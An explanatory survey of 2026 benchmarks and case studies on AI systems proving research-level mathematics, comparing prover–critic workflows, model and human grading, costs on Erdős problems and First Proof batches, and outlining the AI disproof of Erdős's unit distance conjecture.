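One of the 398 problems shows how much this leaves out. In each of *T* rounds, a forecaster sees an outside forecast, which takes one of *m* values, then makes a prediction and learns the outcome. The target is the loss the outside forecaster would have had after replacing each value with the best fixed prediction for the rounds in which it appeared. The theorem assumes an algorithm *A* that, over *n* rounds, loses at most α(*n*) more than the best fixed prediction, where α is concave, meaning that its growth never speeds up. Under this assumption, the forecaster can keep its total loss within *m* · α(*T*/*m*) of the target.

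The published statement includes a construction, which the rewritten problem leaves the prover to find. One construction that works is to run a separate copy of *A* for each of the *m* forecast values. The proof is short once the construction is known. A copy that handles *n* rounds loses at most α(*n*) more than the best fixed prediction for those rounds. Because α is concave, the sum of these bounds is largest when the rounds split evenly, which gives *m* · α(*T*/*m*). With α(*n*) = √*n*, 10,000 rounds and four values, the total excess loss is at most 4 × 50 = 200.

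Rewriting can also create a loophole when a theorem supplies a ready-made algorithm, because a prover might run it on artificial inputs it was not intended for. When the rewriting model identifies this risk, it adds a clause restricting how the prover may use the algorithm.

Three separate calls to GPT-5.5 mark each proof, and at least two must pass it. These judges see the problem but not the published proof, and are instructed to fail any step they are unsure about.

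### Ten fresh tries against ten rounds of criticism

Yang and colleagues tested four models at two or three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works before it answers. Each setting had ten single-shot direct tries at every problem and five prover–verifier discussions of up to ten rounds. The table gives the number of problems, out of 398, for which at least one of the runs produced an accepted proof.

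| Model and effort | One direct try | Ten direct tries | One discussion | Five discussions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 23 | 55 | 75 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 19 | 43 | 64 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 19 | 41 | 54 | 79 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 13 | 28 | 45 | 72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 8 | 21 | 42 | 66 |
| Opus 4.8, max | 3 | 7 | 9 | 18 |
| Opus 4.8, xhigh | 1 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8, high | 1 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
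| Fable 5, xhigh | 27 | 45 | 38 | 61 |
| Fable 5, high | 18 | 58 | 37 | 62 |

At maximum effort, Sol's coverage was 5.8% with one direct try, 13.8% with ten, 18.8% with one discussion and 23.6% with five. It solved 20 more problems with one discussion than with ten direct tries, an increase of about a third. The GPT and Opus models all did better with one discussion than with ten direct tries at every effort level.

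Repeated fresh attempts helped less than one might expect. If Sol had had the same 5.8% chance of solving every problem on each direct try, ten tries would have solved about 179 problems instead of 55. Most of the problems were evidently out of reach for direct tries, however many Sol made. Repeated discussions also tended to succeed on the same problems, as four more discussions added only 19 problems to the first 75.

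Discussion did better than ten direct tries while producing less output. Averaged over the GPT and Opus settings, ten direct tries used about 178,000 input tokens and 128,000 output tokens per problem. One discussion used about 454,000 input tokens, because each round includes the earlier ones as input, and about 51,000 output tokens. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the discussion is slightly cheaper.

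The count of 55 also overstates the benefit of repeated tries, because it assumes that somebody can pick out the correct proof every time. Ten direct tries give the user ten proofs with no indication of which is right, while a discussion ends with one.

One longer attempt was a poor substitute for repeated attempts or revision. Raising Sol's effort from high to maximum increased its output per direct attempt from about 10,000 tokens to 19,000, but the number of problems it solved rose only from 19 to 23.

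Anthropic's Fable 5 is the exception. At high effort it solved 58 problems over ten direct tries but only 37 in one discussion, and at xhigh effort it solved 45 and 38. It also wrote far more per direct try than the other models, 46,000 tokens at high effort and 62,000 at xhigh. Fable 5 plausibly already does much of its criticism and revision before it answers, so an outside critic adds less. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

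Repeated attempts can help more when a question has a short answer that anyone can compare with a known one. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions of this kind, written by 49 mathematicians. One attempt by each of five models left 41 questions unsolved. Twenty runs by each of three of those models reduced the number to 16. Three runs by each of two heavier models then reduced it to 2, solving 14 questions that up to 60 runs of weaker models had missed.

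### Breaking the proof into parts

A second experiment varied the harness and kept the model fixed at GPT-5.5 on xhigh effort. Every workflow had the same call limits, including a maximum of 20 outer rounds per run.

The simplest workflow was again discussion. In the decomposition workflow, the model lists intermediate claims that would together imply the theorem, then tries to prove each one and combine the results. If this fails, it starts again with a new list.

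The tree-search workflow can break the intermediate claims down further. To choose which open claim to work on next, it asks the model to estimate *s*, the chance of finishing what remains of a claim, and κ, the share of the difficulty already dealt with. The claim's value is *s*(1 + κ)/2, so a claim with *s* = 0.6 and κ = 0.5 scores 0.45. The search adds a bonus for rarely visited claims and multiplies the sum by the claim's estimated importance to the whole proof.

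In the planning workflow, the model draws up a network of claims in which later claims may rely on earlier ones. After a failure, it revises the whole network.

| Workflow | One run | Five runs | Input tokens per run | Output tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 60 (15.1%) | 84 (21.1%) | 12.1 million | 1.0 million |
| Decomposition | 73 (18.3%) | 93 (23.4%) | 25.6 million | 3.9 million |
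| Tree search | 77 (19.3%) | 96 (24.1%) | 27.4 million | 3.9 million |
| Planning | 72 (18.1%) | 101 (25.4%) | 60.4 million | 9.0 million |

The token figures are averages over only ten randomly chosen problems, but the differences between them are large. Over five runs each, planning solved 17 more problems than discussion, but each planning run used five times as many input tokens and nine times as many output tokens. Five discussion runs together solved 84 problems, against 72 for one planning run, with about the same input and roughly half the output. Planning is worthwhile only for solving the few problems that remain after repeated runs of the workflows that use fewer tokens.

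Tree search barely improved on plain decomposition. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's estimates of which claims are promising are too unreliable to guide a search.

A large harness can make up for an older model. GPT-5.5 with planning solved 101 problems over five runs, more than the newer Sol at maximum effort solved in five short discussions, but GPT-5.5 used far more tokens.

### How far to trust the model judges

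All these totals depend on GPT-5.5's marking. One of the paper's authors checked ten accepted proofs, which GPT-5.5 had written through discussion, and found all ten correct. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because even if a quarter of all accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of ten would all be correct about 6% of the time. Nobody checked the rejected proofs, so the judges may also have rejected correct ones.

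The judges do not seem lax, at least with weaker models. Opus 4.8 at high effort wrote 3,980 proofs in its ten direct tries, and the judges accepted proofs of only four problems. A stronger model's wrong proofs may be harder to catch.

Yang and colleagues also had Opus 4.8 re-mark the discussion proofs of the GPT and Opus models. The ranking of the settings stayed the same, and no total changed by more than six problems. GPT-5.5's totals fell the most, from 66 to 60 problems at high effort and from 72 to 68 at xhigh, which suggests that it marks its own proofs a little leniently.

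The workflow results were less stable. With Opus 4.8 as judge, planning solved 103 problems and decomposition 96, while tree search fell from 96 to 84 and discussion from 84 to 72. The paper reports no second marking for the direct tries, so the central comparison of 75 with 55 depends on GPT-5.5's marking alone. Revising a proof to satisfy a model critic might also make a model judge more likely to accept it without making it more correct.

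*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026), which asks models to prove lemmas from new papers, shows how much results can depend on the choice of judge. GPT-5.5 wrote proofs for 120 lemmas from April 2026. GPT-5.5 itself accepted 49 of them, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 62 and Gemini 3.1 accepted 79. In an earlier round, human experts reviewed 44 proofs that model judges had accepted and confirmed between 67% and 83% of them, depending on the model.

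Some researchers do not rely on model judges for hard proofs. In *GTBench* (2026), a graph-theory benchmark, three experienced graders marked all 11 graduate-level proof problems. The benchmark's model judge was GPT-4o, now an old model.

### TCS-Bench and a judge that sees the answer

Proofs are easier to mark against a reference proof. *TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built from papers published at the STOC, FOCS and SODA conferences between 2020 and 2026. Each task supplies up to 10,000 tokens of context, which, unlike in TCSAlgBench, can include lemmas from the source paper. Hiding some of these lemmas makes a task harder.

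Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, compares each proof with the published one four times, and a proof passes if the model approves it at least three times. To calibrate this judge, experts labelled 100 model-written proofs, 50 as correct and 50 as incorrect. The judge agreed with them on more than 90%. Paparas and colleagues seem to have measured this on the same 100 proofs they used to tune the judge's prompt, so its accuracy on new proofs may be lower.

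Even a 10% error rate in the judge would make weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. If it misjudged 10% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones, a model that proved 25% of the tasks would score 30%, and one that proved 72.5% would score 68%.

| System | Score on 300 tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 DeepThink | 52% |
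| GPT-5.6 Pro | 68% |
| Colosseum harness with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% |
| Colosseum harness with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.0% |
| Colosseum, choosing between the two proofs | 71.0% |

Opus 5's score mostly reflects a 128,000-token limit, which it reached on 162 tasks before giving an answer. It proved about 70% of the others, though these were probably the easier ones.

Google's Colosseum harness explores strategies, splits the proof into sections, uses critics to find errors in each section and repairs what fails. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 30.3% to 54.0%. This large gain doesn't isolate the effect of criticism, because the harness also uses far more computation than a single attempt. It generates 32 candidate strategies and merges them in 30 further steps before it starts on a proof (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, *Stellar Colosseum*, 2026).

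The rise to 71.0% came from choosing well between two proofs, one by Gemini 3.1 Pro and one by Gemini 3.7 Flash. Flash wrote eight critiques of the Pro proof. If Flash judged the proof correct in at least five of them, the harness submitted it; otherwise it submitted Flash's proof. This solved 213 tasks, 48 more than the better single run. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's internal verifier as the selector, the score was 64.7%.

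Paparas and colleagues conclude that a model judges its own proofs poorly and another model's proofs fairly well. When one correct and one incorrect proof were picked at random, the cross-model critiques rated the correct one higher up to about 90% of the time. Repeated attempts are therefore more useful when a different model selects among them. The two papers disagree about how much room for improvement remained. Paparas and colleagues count 217 tasks that at least one of the two runs solved, while Lin and colleagues report 77.3%, which would be 232.

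### Old proofs and true statements

Models may have seen the proofs of published theorems in training. To test for this contamination, Yang and colleagues divided their problems by whether the source paper first appeared online before or after each model's assumed training cutoff. If the models were recalling proofs, they should do better on the earlier papers. Over five discussions, Sol at maximum effort solved 58 of 262 earlier problems (22.1%) and 36 of 136 later ones (26.5%). The solve rate was higher on the later papers in seven of the ten settings, and the differences ranged from 4.0 percentage points in favour of the earlier papers to 4.3 in favour of the later ones.

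That makes large-scale recall unlikely, but the check is coarse because the two groups may differ in difficulty and the cutoff dates are assumptions. Contamination is a greater worry for TCS-Bench because its tasks are public and it includes papers from as early as 2020.

Both benchmarks also help the prover by including only true statements. A prover told to find a proof can ignore the possibility of a counterexample, and the statement already contains the right bound. Researchers working on an open question do not know whether their conjecture is true or its bound is right. For example, one of the conjectures behind the Gödel Test had the wrong formula. People have also already chosen worthwhile questions for the benchmarks and, in TCSAlgBench, gathered the relevant literature.

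In both studies the critic was a model, so the gains from discussion show what revision can do without human insight, but not how much an expert's corrections would add.

### Newer models

Apparently nobody has published scores on either benchmark for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The nearest substitute is TCSExam, a test from Tsinghua University and Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. 字母榜's *姚期智杨植麟联手，让数学家松了一口气* (2026) reports that the test's 20 proof problems come from theoretical computer science papers published between 2023 and 2026. Models must write the proofs in Lean, which checks them automatically, so the grading doesn't depend on judges.

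In *9个前沿大模型，如何证明人类数学极限？* (范, 2026), GPT-6 Astra proved 14 of the 20 theorems when given only their statements. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 38.3%, and most of the other seven models scored below 10%. Yang and colleagues ran baseline agents on 221 Lean versions of their own problems and the agents proved none, but both the problems and the agents were different from 范's.

TCSExam also tested prompts that supplied intermediate lemmas and proof ideas. With this help, Kimi K3 proved 7 theorems instead of 3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash proved 6 instead of none. For these weaker models, finding the right intermediate steps was evidently a large part of the difficulty, which fits the gains from decomposition in TCSAlgBench.

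Human experts have also graded newer models. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) consisted of ten problems, each with an unpublished proof of at most 12 pages. Thirty reviewers marked the answers without knowing which system had written them. It reports that a single query to GPT-6 Astra per problem solved seven of the ten for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a harness that runs Astra together with other models, solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times the cost. With only ten problems, the size of ProofCouncil's advantage is uncertain.

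## Open problems attempted under fixed conditions without human help

The theorems in TCSAlgBench and TCS-Bench already had proofs. Several groups have also measured how often models succeed on open problems. They fixed the list of problems beforehand, let the models work alone and reported the failures.

### Sixty-eight Erdős problems at $300 each

In August 2026 Thomas Bloom's catalogue held 1,217 Erdős problems, 652 of them open. Many of the open ones were obscure and had never received much effort. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 65 problems, comprising 68 separate conjectures. He picked those he found hardest and most interesting, and required that a human solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

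The list reflects one mathematician's taste, and its entries overlap a little. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs of members have the same sum. One new idea might settle several of these seven. Three more concern the same unknown number, the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. That number is 5, 6 or 7, and each value has its own conjecture.

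A model can settle a conjecture by proving either it or its negation in Lean. If a benchmark asks for an explicit object instead, the task is impossible when no such object exists. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Epoch AI's earlier collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, comes with an estimate that 10% to 40% of its tasks are unsolvable.

Each model works in a sealed environment with no internet access. It has Lean, a computer algebra system, Python and the text of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, and it can delegate work to subagents. A separate program, Comparator, accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the stated theorem from Lean's three standard axioms. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends when it succeeds or reaches the limit of $300 or 72 hours.

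GPT-6 Astra settled Problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and Problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. All its other attempts failed, as did every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and by Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Astra could spend more than the rules allowed because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch's software charged it at Sol's rates, which were about half Astra's own. Astra's failed attempts therefore used $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost and dropped a disproof of Problem 1, Erdős's conjecture on subset sums, because it had cost $405. The correction is imperfect because Astra paced its work by a budget display that understated its spending.

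### Repeated attempts on the same problems

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and various changes to the harness. Its total rose to five conjectures. These are all its successes, including those in the benchmark run:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
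| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Luck seems to have had little effect on the benchmark score. Astra settled Problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300, and each success on the other three problems cost more than that. A second run under the same rules would therefore probably have produced the same two solutions. Luck did affect the price, since the most expensive disproof of Problem 74 cost almost six times as much as the cheapest.

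Above $300, the outcome became less predictable. Astra's chance of solving Problem 548 may be about one in three per attempt, but this is only a rough estimate because the attempts differed in budget and setup.

Repeated attempts did not solve most of the list. Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, two to five on each, and all failed. If each attempt had had a 2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would have been about 97%.

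The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, an average of at least $44,000 for each of the five conjectures.

Successful attempts at the same problem sometimes used different arguments. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of Problem 74 and three among the four proofs of Problem 126, while the two disproofs of Problem 1 looked essentially the same.

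### What Astra proved

Problem 126 is about the sums of two distinct members of a set of *n* whole numbers, and the minimum number of different primes that divide at least one of those sums. For {1, 2, 3, 4}, the sums are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that the minimum grows at least as fast as log *n*, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra's three arguments gave lower bounds that grow as *n* to the power 1/8, 1/3 and 1/2. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, the 1934 bound is about 14 and Astra's strongest is 1,000.

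Problem 74 concerns graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. Suppose any *n* points in a graph can be coloured with two colours, so that linked points always differ, after deleting at most *f*(*n*) links. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly *f* grows. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours always suffice if *f* grows slowly enough, which required an argument about all such graphs rather than a single counterexample.

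The proof for Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is short enough to outline. The conjecture is that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links contains every tree with *k* points. This threshold cannot be lower. For example, three separate triangles have nine points and nine links, exactly (4 − 2) × 9/2, but contain no tree with four points. Adding a tenth link among the nine points would create both four-point trees, the path and the three-armed star.

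Suppose a graph has *n* points and *m* links and lacks some tree with *k* points. For each of the *n*! orders of the points, the proof counts the links at the first point. These counts add up to 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, because each link has two ends and each end comes first in (*n* − 1)! orders. The main step is an induction on the tree, which proves that this total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Dividing by (*n* − 1)! gives 2*m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*, so a graph with more links must contain the tree. For the three triangles, the total and its upper bound are both 18 × 8!.

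Bloom considers the proof for Problem 571 the hardest of the five. It shows that for every fraction α from 1 up to but not including 2, there is a two-colourable graph *G* such that the largest number of links *n* points can have without containing *G* grows like *n* to the power α. Lean has verified that the proof is correct, but Bloom expects that mathematicians will need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

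### How the Lean rule lowers the count

Comparator makes false successes very unlikely, but a correct argument can still fail because the model must write the whole proof in Lean within the same $300 budget. That includes proving any published theorem it relies on that Lean's library lacks. An argument that grew as much in Lean as the unit distance disproof did would probably have scored nothing.

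The rules also give no credit for partial results. Showing that an answer would imply a famous open conjecture counts as a failure, even though mathematicians often treat this as settling the question for practical purposes.

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that only 42% of the 372 results they counted in OpenAI's October 2026 release came with a complete Lean proof. This suggests that requiring Lean proofs could exclude many results, though the share might have been higher if every result had needed one.

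According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026, about two months after the benchmark's launch. The 17 include Astra's five and many from OpenAI's release. This total is not a benchmark score, because the solvers outside Epoch worked under different budgets and rules.

### Two sweeps by Google DeepMind

In early 2026, Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 conjectures, a much larger and less selective list than Bloom's. Thirteen answers passed grading, but only four were new mathematics, about 0.6% of the conjectures.

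The company's later search required Lean proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that the best agent settled 9 of 353 open Erdős statements, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. A basic agent that alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean settled the same nine Erdős statements, but cost more on the hardest ones.

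The count of nine is hard to interpret, even with Lean proofs. The list included parts and variants of problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements came from only seven problems. Four of these were clearly settled. In a fifth, the word "density" had three possible meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and the third remains open. Of the last two problems, the agent settled some parts of one and a variant of the other.

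### First Proof's three batches

Every First Proof problem already has an unpublished human proof, so it is solvable and a model cannot have seen the answer in training.

The first batch, in February 2026, was informal. The organisers posted ten problems and gave companies and the public a week to attempt them. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that AI systems together solved at least six, but that some answers were nearly impossible to vet. It was also sometimes unclear how much mathematicians had helped.

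OpenAI thought at least five of the ten answers in its entry were probably right, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. OpenAI also said its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising. The blogger siliconreckoner pointed out in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that the rules forbade this.

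For the second batch, published in June, the organisers ran four systems themselves for up to 24 hours each. An answer passed if the editors considered it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ProofCouncil harness passed six problems, a harness from UCLA and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five each, and a Princeton harness passed one. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as "six or seven", and First Proof's later figures imply that ProofCouncil passed seven.

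Three of the ten problems were clearly combinatorial. All four systems passed the one about matchings, three passed the one in algebraic combinatorics, and none passed the one about matroids. Two more problems came from neighbouring fields, discrete geometry and discrete probability. The four systems earned 11 of 20 possible passes on these five problems and 6 of 20 on the other five. That is too little data to conclude that combinatorics is easier for these systems.

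Grading took a lot of work. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, who conceived the project with Rachel Ward, told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

### The October batch

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gave five systems one try at each of its ten problems between October 2 and 5, with 24 hours per system and no human input. Thirty reviewers then met at Carnegie Mellon University and gave the answers separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work.

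Correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct. Withholding an answer scored zero, so withholding a proof that was probably wrong was better than submitting it.

| System | Models it used | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | itself, at maximum effort | 7 |
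| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

A harness can make a strong model perform worse. The MerLean harness got four answers right using GPT-6 Astra, while a single query to Astra got seven. Siege, Anthropic's entry, withheld five answers and was right on three of the other five. Humanize was the only system built on an open-weight model. It cost about $2,000, and every answer it submitted had major errors.

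ProofCouncil was the best system but expensive. Its nine correct answers cost about $210 each, compared with about $5 each for Astra's seven, so the net gain of two correct answers cost more than $900 apiece. Jiang and colleagues report that ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra missed, but failed one about geodesic boundaries, on which Astra scored 0.67. Together, the two systems solved all ten problems.

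Both also cost less than in the second batch, when ProofCouncil cost $3,200 and OpenAI's model $117. Each got two more problems right in October, but the models were newer and the problems were different.

The answers scored lower for writing than for mathematics. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition. Citations had still improved since the second batch. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) recall in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* that the missing credit in several second-batch answers would have counted as plagiarism if a person had submitted them.

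Few of the October problems seem to have been combinatorial. First Proof describes the fields as ranging from geometry and topology to statistics and dynamics. Of the seven problems that Jiang and colleagues name, only "hyperfield cubes" suggests a link to combinatorics, because hyperfields (number systems in which a sum can have several values) appear in matroid theory. The batch is therefore better evidence about research mathematics in general than about combinatorics.

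Jiang and colleagues later ran their own harness, Ansatz, on the same ten problems, with Astra as its main model and no web access. They reported proofs of the same nine problems as ProofCouncil, but no expert has graded these proofs. One of the nine came after the team lifted the time limit and restarted two problems.

An earlier experiment of theirs gives reason for caution about ungraded proofs. The agents that wrote the intermediate claims also reviewed them, and rejected only 3 of 831. A separate model then rejected 20 of 206 claims that had passed. The 206 were not a random sample, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than one in ten.

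### Conjectures drawn at random

Jenne and colleagues drew 200 papers at random from recent mathematics preprints that contained an open conjecture and took one conjecture from each, whereas Bloom and the First Proof editors chose their problems. More conjectures in the pool came from combinatorics than from any other field.

GPT-5.6 Sol first attempted all 200 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then attempted the ones Sol left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro attempted the remainder. Both later models were given the earlier attempts. The three models proposed solutions to 82, 26 and 17 conjectures respectively, 125 in total. Their median costs per attempt were $0.97, $0.41 and $1.71.

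These proposed solutions are unconfirmed. A fresh copy of the same model accepted 84% of them, but no expert checked any. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a rate of newly solved problems.

Many of the answers were also less interesting than the total suggests. About 60% of the counterexamples that passed review in the first two passes were objects that a specialist would try early. Some exploited careless wording by using a case that the conjecture was probably meant to exclude, such as a graph with a single point. Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that a later preprint had already settled.

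Unresolved answers often looked close to a solution, with a median of five to eight proved statements per answer. But neither the length of an answer nor its number of proved statements predicted whether the next pass would succeed.

### Prominent problems and counterexamples

Famous problems are another test, because nobody can pick them to make a model look good. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The count measures what AI has changed in mathematics, but it doesn't give a success rate per attempt because it has no fixed budget or list of attempts.

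Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 21%, according to Leech and colleagues. These figures don't support the common suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples.

For the randomly drawn conjectures, the figure was 70 of 125, or 56%. The difference is probably because people have tested prominent conjectures for years and ruled out the easy counterexamples, while a conjecture in a new preprint may have had little testing, and its wording may omit an intended assumption.

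### Why 3% and 90% do not conflict

The scores come from different kinds of problem, proof and budget.

| Test | Problems | Proofs | Spending per problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 hard open conjectures | Lean | up to $300 | 2 solved (3%) |
| First Proof, October, GPT-6 Astra | 10 with short unpublished proofs | prose, graded by experts | about $4 | 7 solved (70%) |
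| First Proof, October, ProofCouncil | the same 10 | prose, graded by experts | about $190 | 9 solved (90%) |
| Jenne and colleagues | 200 random recent conjectures | prose, reviewed by a model | about $1 to $3 | solutions proposed for 125 (63%) |

Budget cannot explain the gap between Astra's results on the two tests, since Astra could spend about 80 times as much on each Erdős problem as it spent on each First Proof problem. Within each test, however, spending more helped. A larger budget raised Astra's total on the Erdős list from two to five, and ProofCouncil solved two more First Proof problems by spending more.

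The Lean requirement probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it. In the TCSExam test, Astra proved 14 of 20 recent theorems in Lean, the same 70% it achieved with prose proofs in First Proof. The comparison is loose, because the TCSExam theorems were already public and may have been easier to state in Lean. Still, Astra can evidently write Lean proofs of research-level results when a proof of moderate length exists.

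That leaves difficulty as the main cause. First Proof admits only problems with a proof of at most 12 pages, so all of them are known to be solvable. Bloom chose conjectures that had mostly resisted decades of work by specialists, and many of them may have no short proof.

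## Open conjectures settled with little or no steering

The best-known conjectures that models settled in 2026 were not part of any benchmark with a fixed list of problems. Someone gave a model a conjecture, the model returned the decisive argument, and experts confirmed it. The prompts contained very little mathematics beyond the problem itself, and nobody corrected the model as it worked. These cases are good evidence of what a model can find by itself, but their published records give few details about what surrounded the successful run.

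### The unit distance problem

Among *n* points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a unit square grid gives about 2*n*.

Erdős asked for the maximum in 1946 and noticed that a grid can have more pairs at a chosen distance if that distance is longer than the spacing. In a grid with spacing 1, a step of 1 across and 8 up has length √65, and so does a step of 4 across and 7 up, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Reversing directions and swapping coordinates gives 16 such steps, so every point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances 1, which gives about 8*n* unit-distance pairs.

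Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways do better still, but they are larger and need a larger grid. Erdős's best grids have about *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n* pairs, where *c* is a constant, so the exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, which would mean that any fixed exponent above 1 is too high once *n* is large enough. The best proven upper bound is *n* to the power 4/3, from 1984.

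Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof of his conjecture on unit distances. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + δ) unit distances.

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* includes the prompt and the model's answer. Another AI system wrote the prompt, which defines the problem, asks for a proof or disproof of Erdős's bound, and says that partial progress does not count. The prompt suggests no method and gives no hint whether the bound is true. An AI grading pipeline rated the answer as very likely correct before any OpenAI researcher studied it.

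### How number theory supplies the points

Each grid point (*a*, *b*) can be written as *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. These numbers are the Gaussian integers, in which some ordinary primes split into two factors, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). The two factors of each prime are conjugates, meaning they differ only in the sign of *i*. Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a step of length √65 on the grid, such as (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* or (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*. Each further prime that splits doubles the number of steps of equal length.

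Each further prime also makes the steps longer. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, gives a rough estimate of the trade-off. If the primes are all of size about *T*, the exponent is about 1 + log 2/log *T*, which is 1.18 for primes near 50 and 1.05 for primes near a million. In the Gaussian integers, a larger grid has more neighbours per point only if more primes go into the distance, so *T* has to grow and the exponent falls back to 1.

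The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. With √3 added to the Gaussian integers, 13 also equals (4 + √3)(4 − √3), and it splits into four factors that form two conjugate pairs. In larger systems a suitable prime splits into more pairs. If each of *t* primes has *f* pairs, choosing one factor from every pair gives 2 to the power *tf* products. The number of points needed also grows exponentially with *f*, so *T* does not change and the exponent stays above 1.

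That count ignores some losses, the first of which comes from factorisation. In large number systems the "factors" are ideals, which are certain sets of numbers, and a product of ideals need not correspond to a single number. The ideals fall into a finite number *h* of classes, so at least 2^(*tf*)/*h* of the products lie in the same class. The ratio of any two products in that class corresponds to a number α, and dividing α by its conjugate gives a number of length exactly 1. The proof uses many different numbers of this kind as the steps.

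The proof next turns numbers into points. A number that contains √3 has two images in the plane, one for each sign of the root, and in general a number has *f* images. Together they place the number in a space of 2*f* dimensions, where the numbers with a fixed denominator form a lattice. The proof keeps the lattice points whose images all lie within a disc of radius *R*. Each step has length 1 in every image, and it counts only if it stays inside the disc in all of them. For a fixed *R*, the share of steps that stay inside shrinks exponentially as *f* grows. The total number of steps also grows exponentially, and if *R* is large enough this growth outpaces the shrinking share, so the average number of steps per point that stay inside still rises exponentially with *f*. Projecting the kept points onto one image then gives distinct points in the plane, with a unit distance for every step that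 stayed inside.

This works only if suitable number systems exist for ever larger *f*, with the same primes splitting fully in each and with *h* growing slowly enough. The model used a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich from the 1960s. If the group that describes the symmetries of a tower of such systems has *d* generators and at most *d*²/4 relations, the group is infinite and the tower never ends. Forcing a prime to split adds relations.

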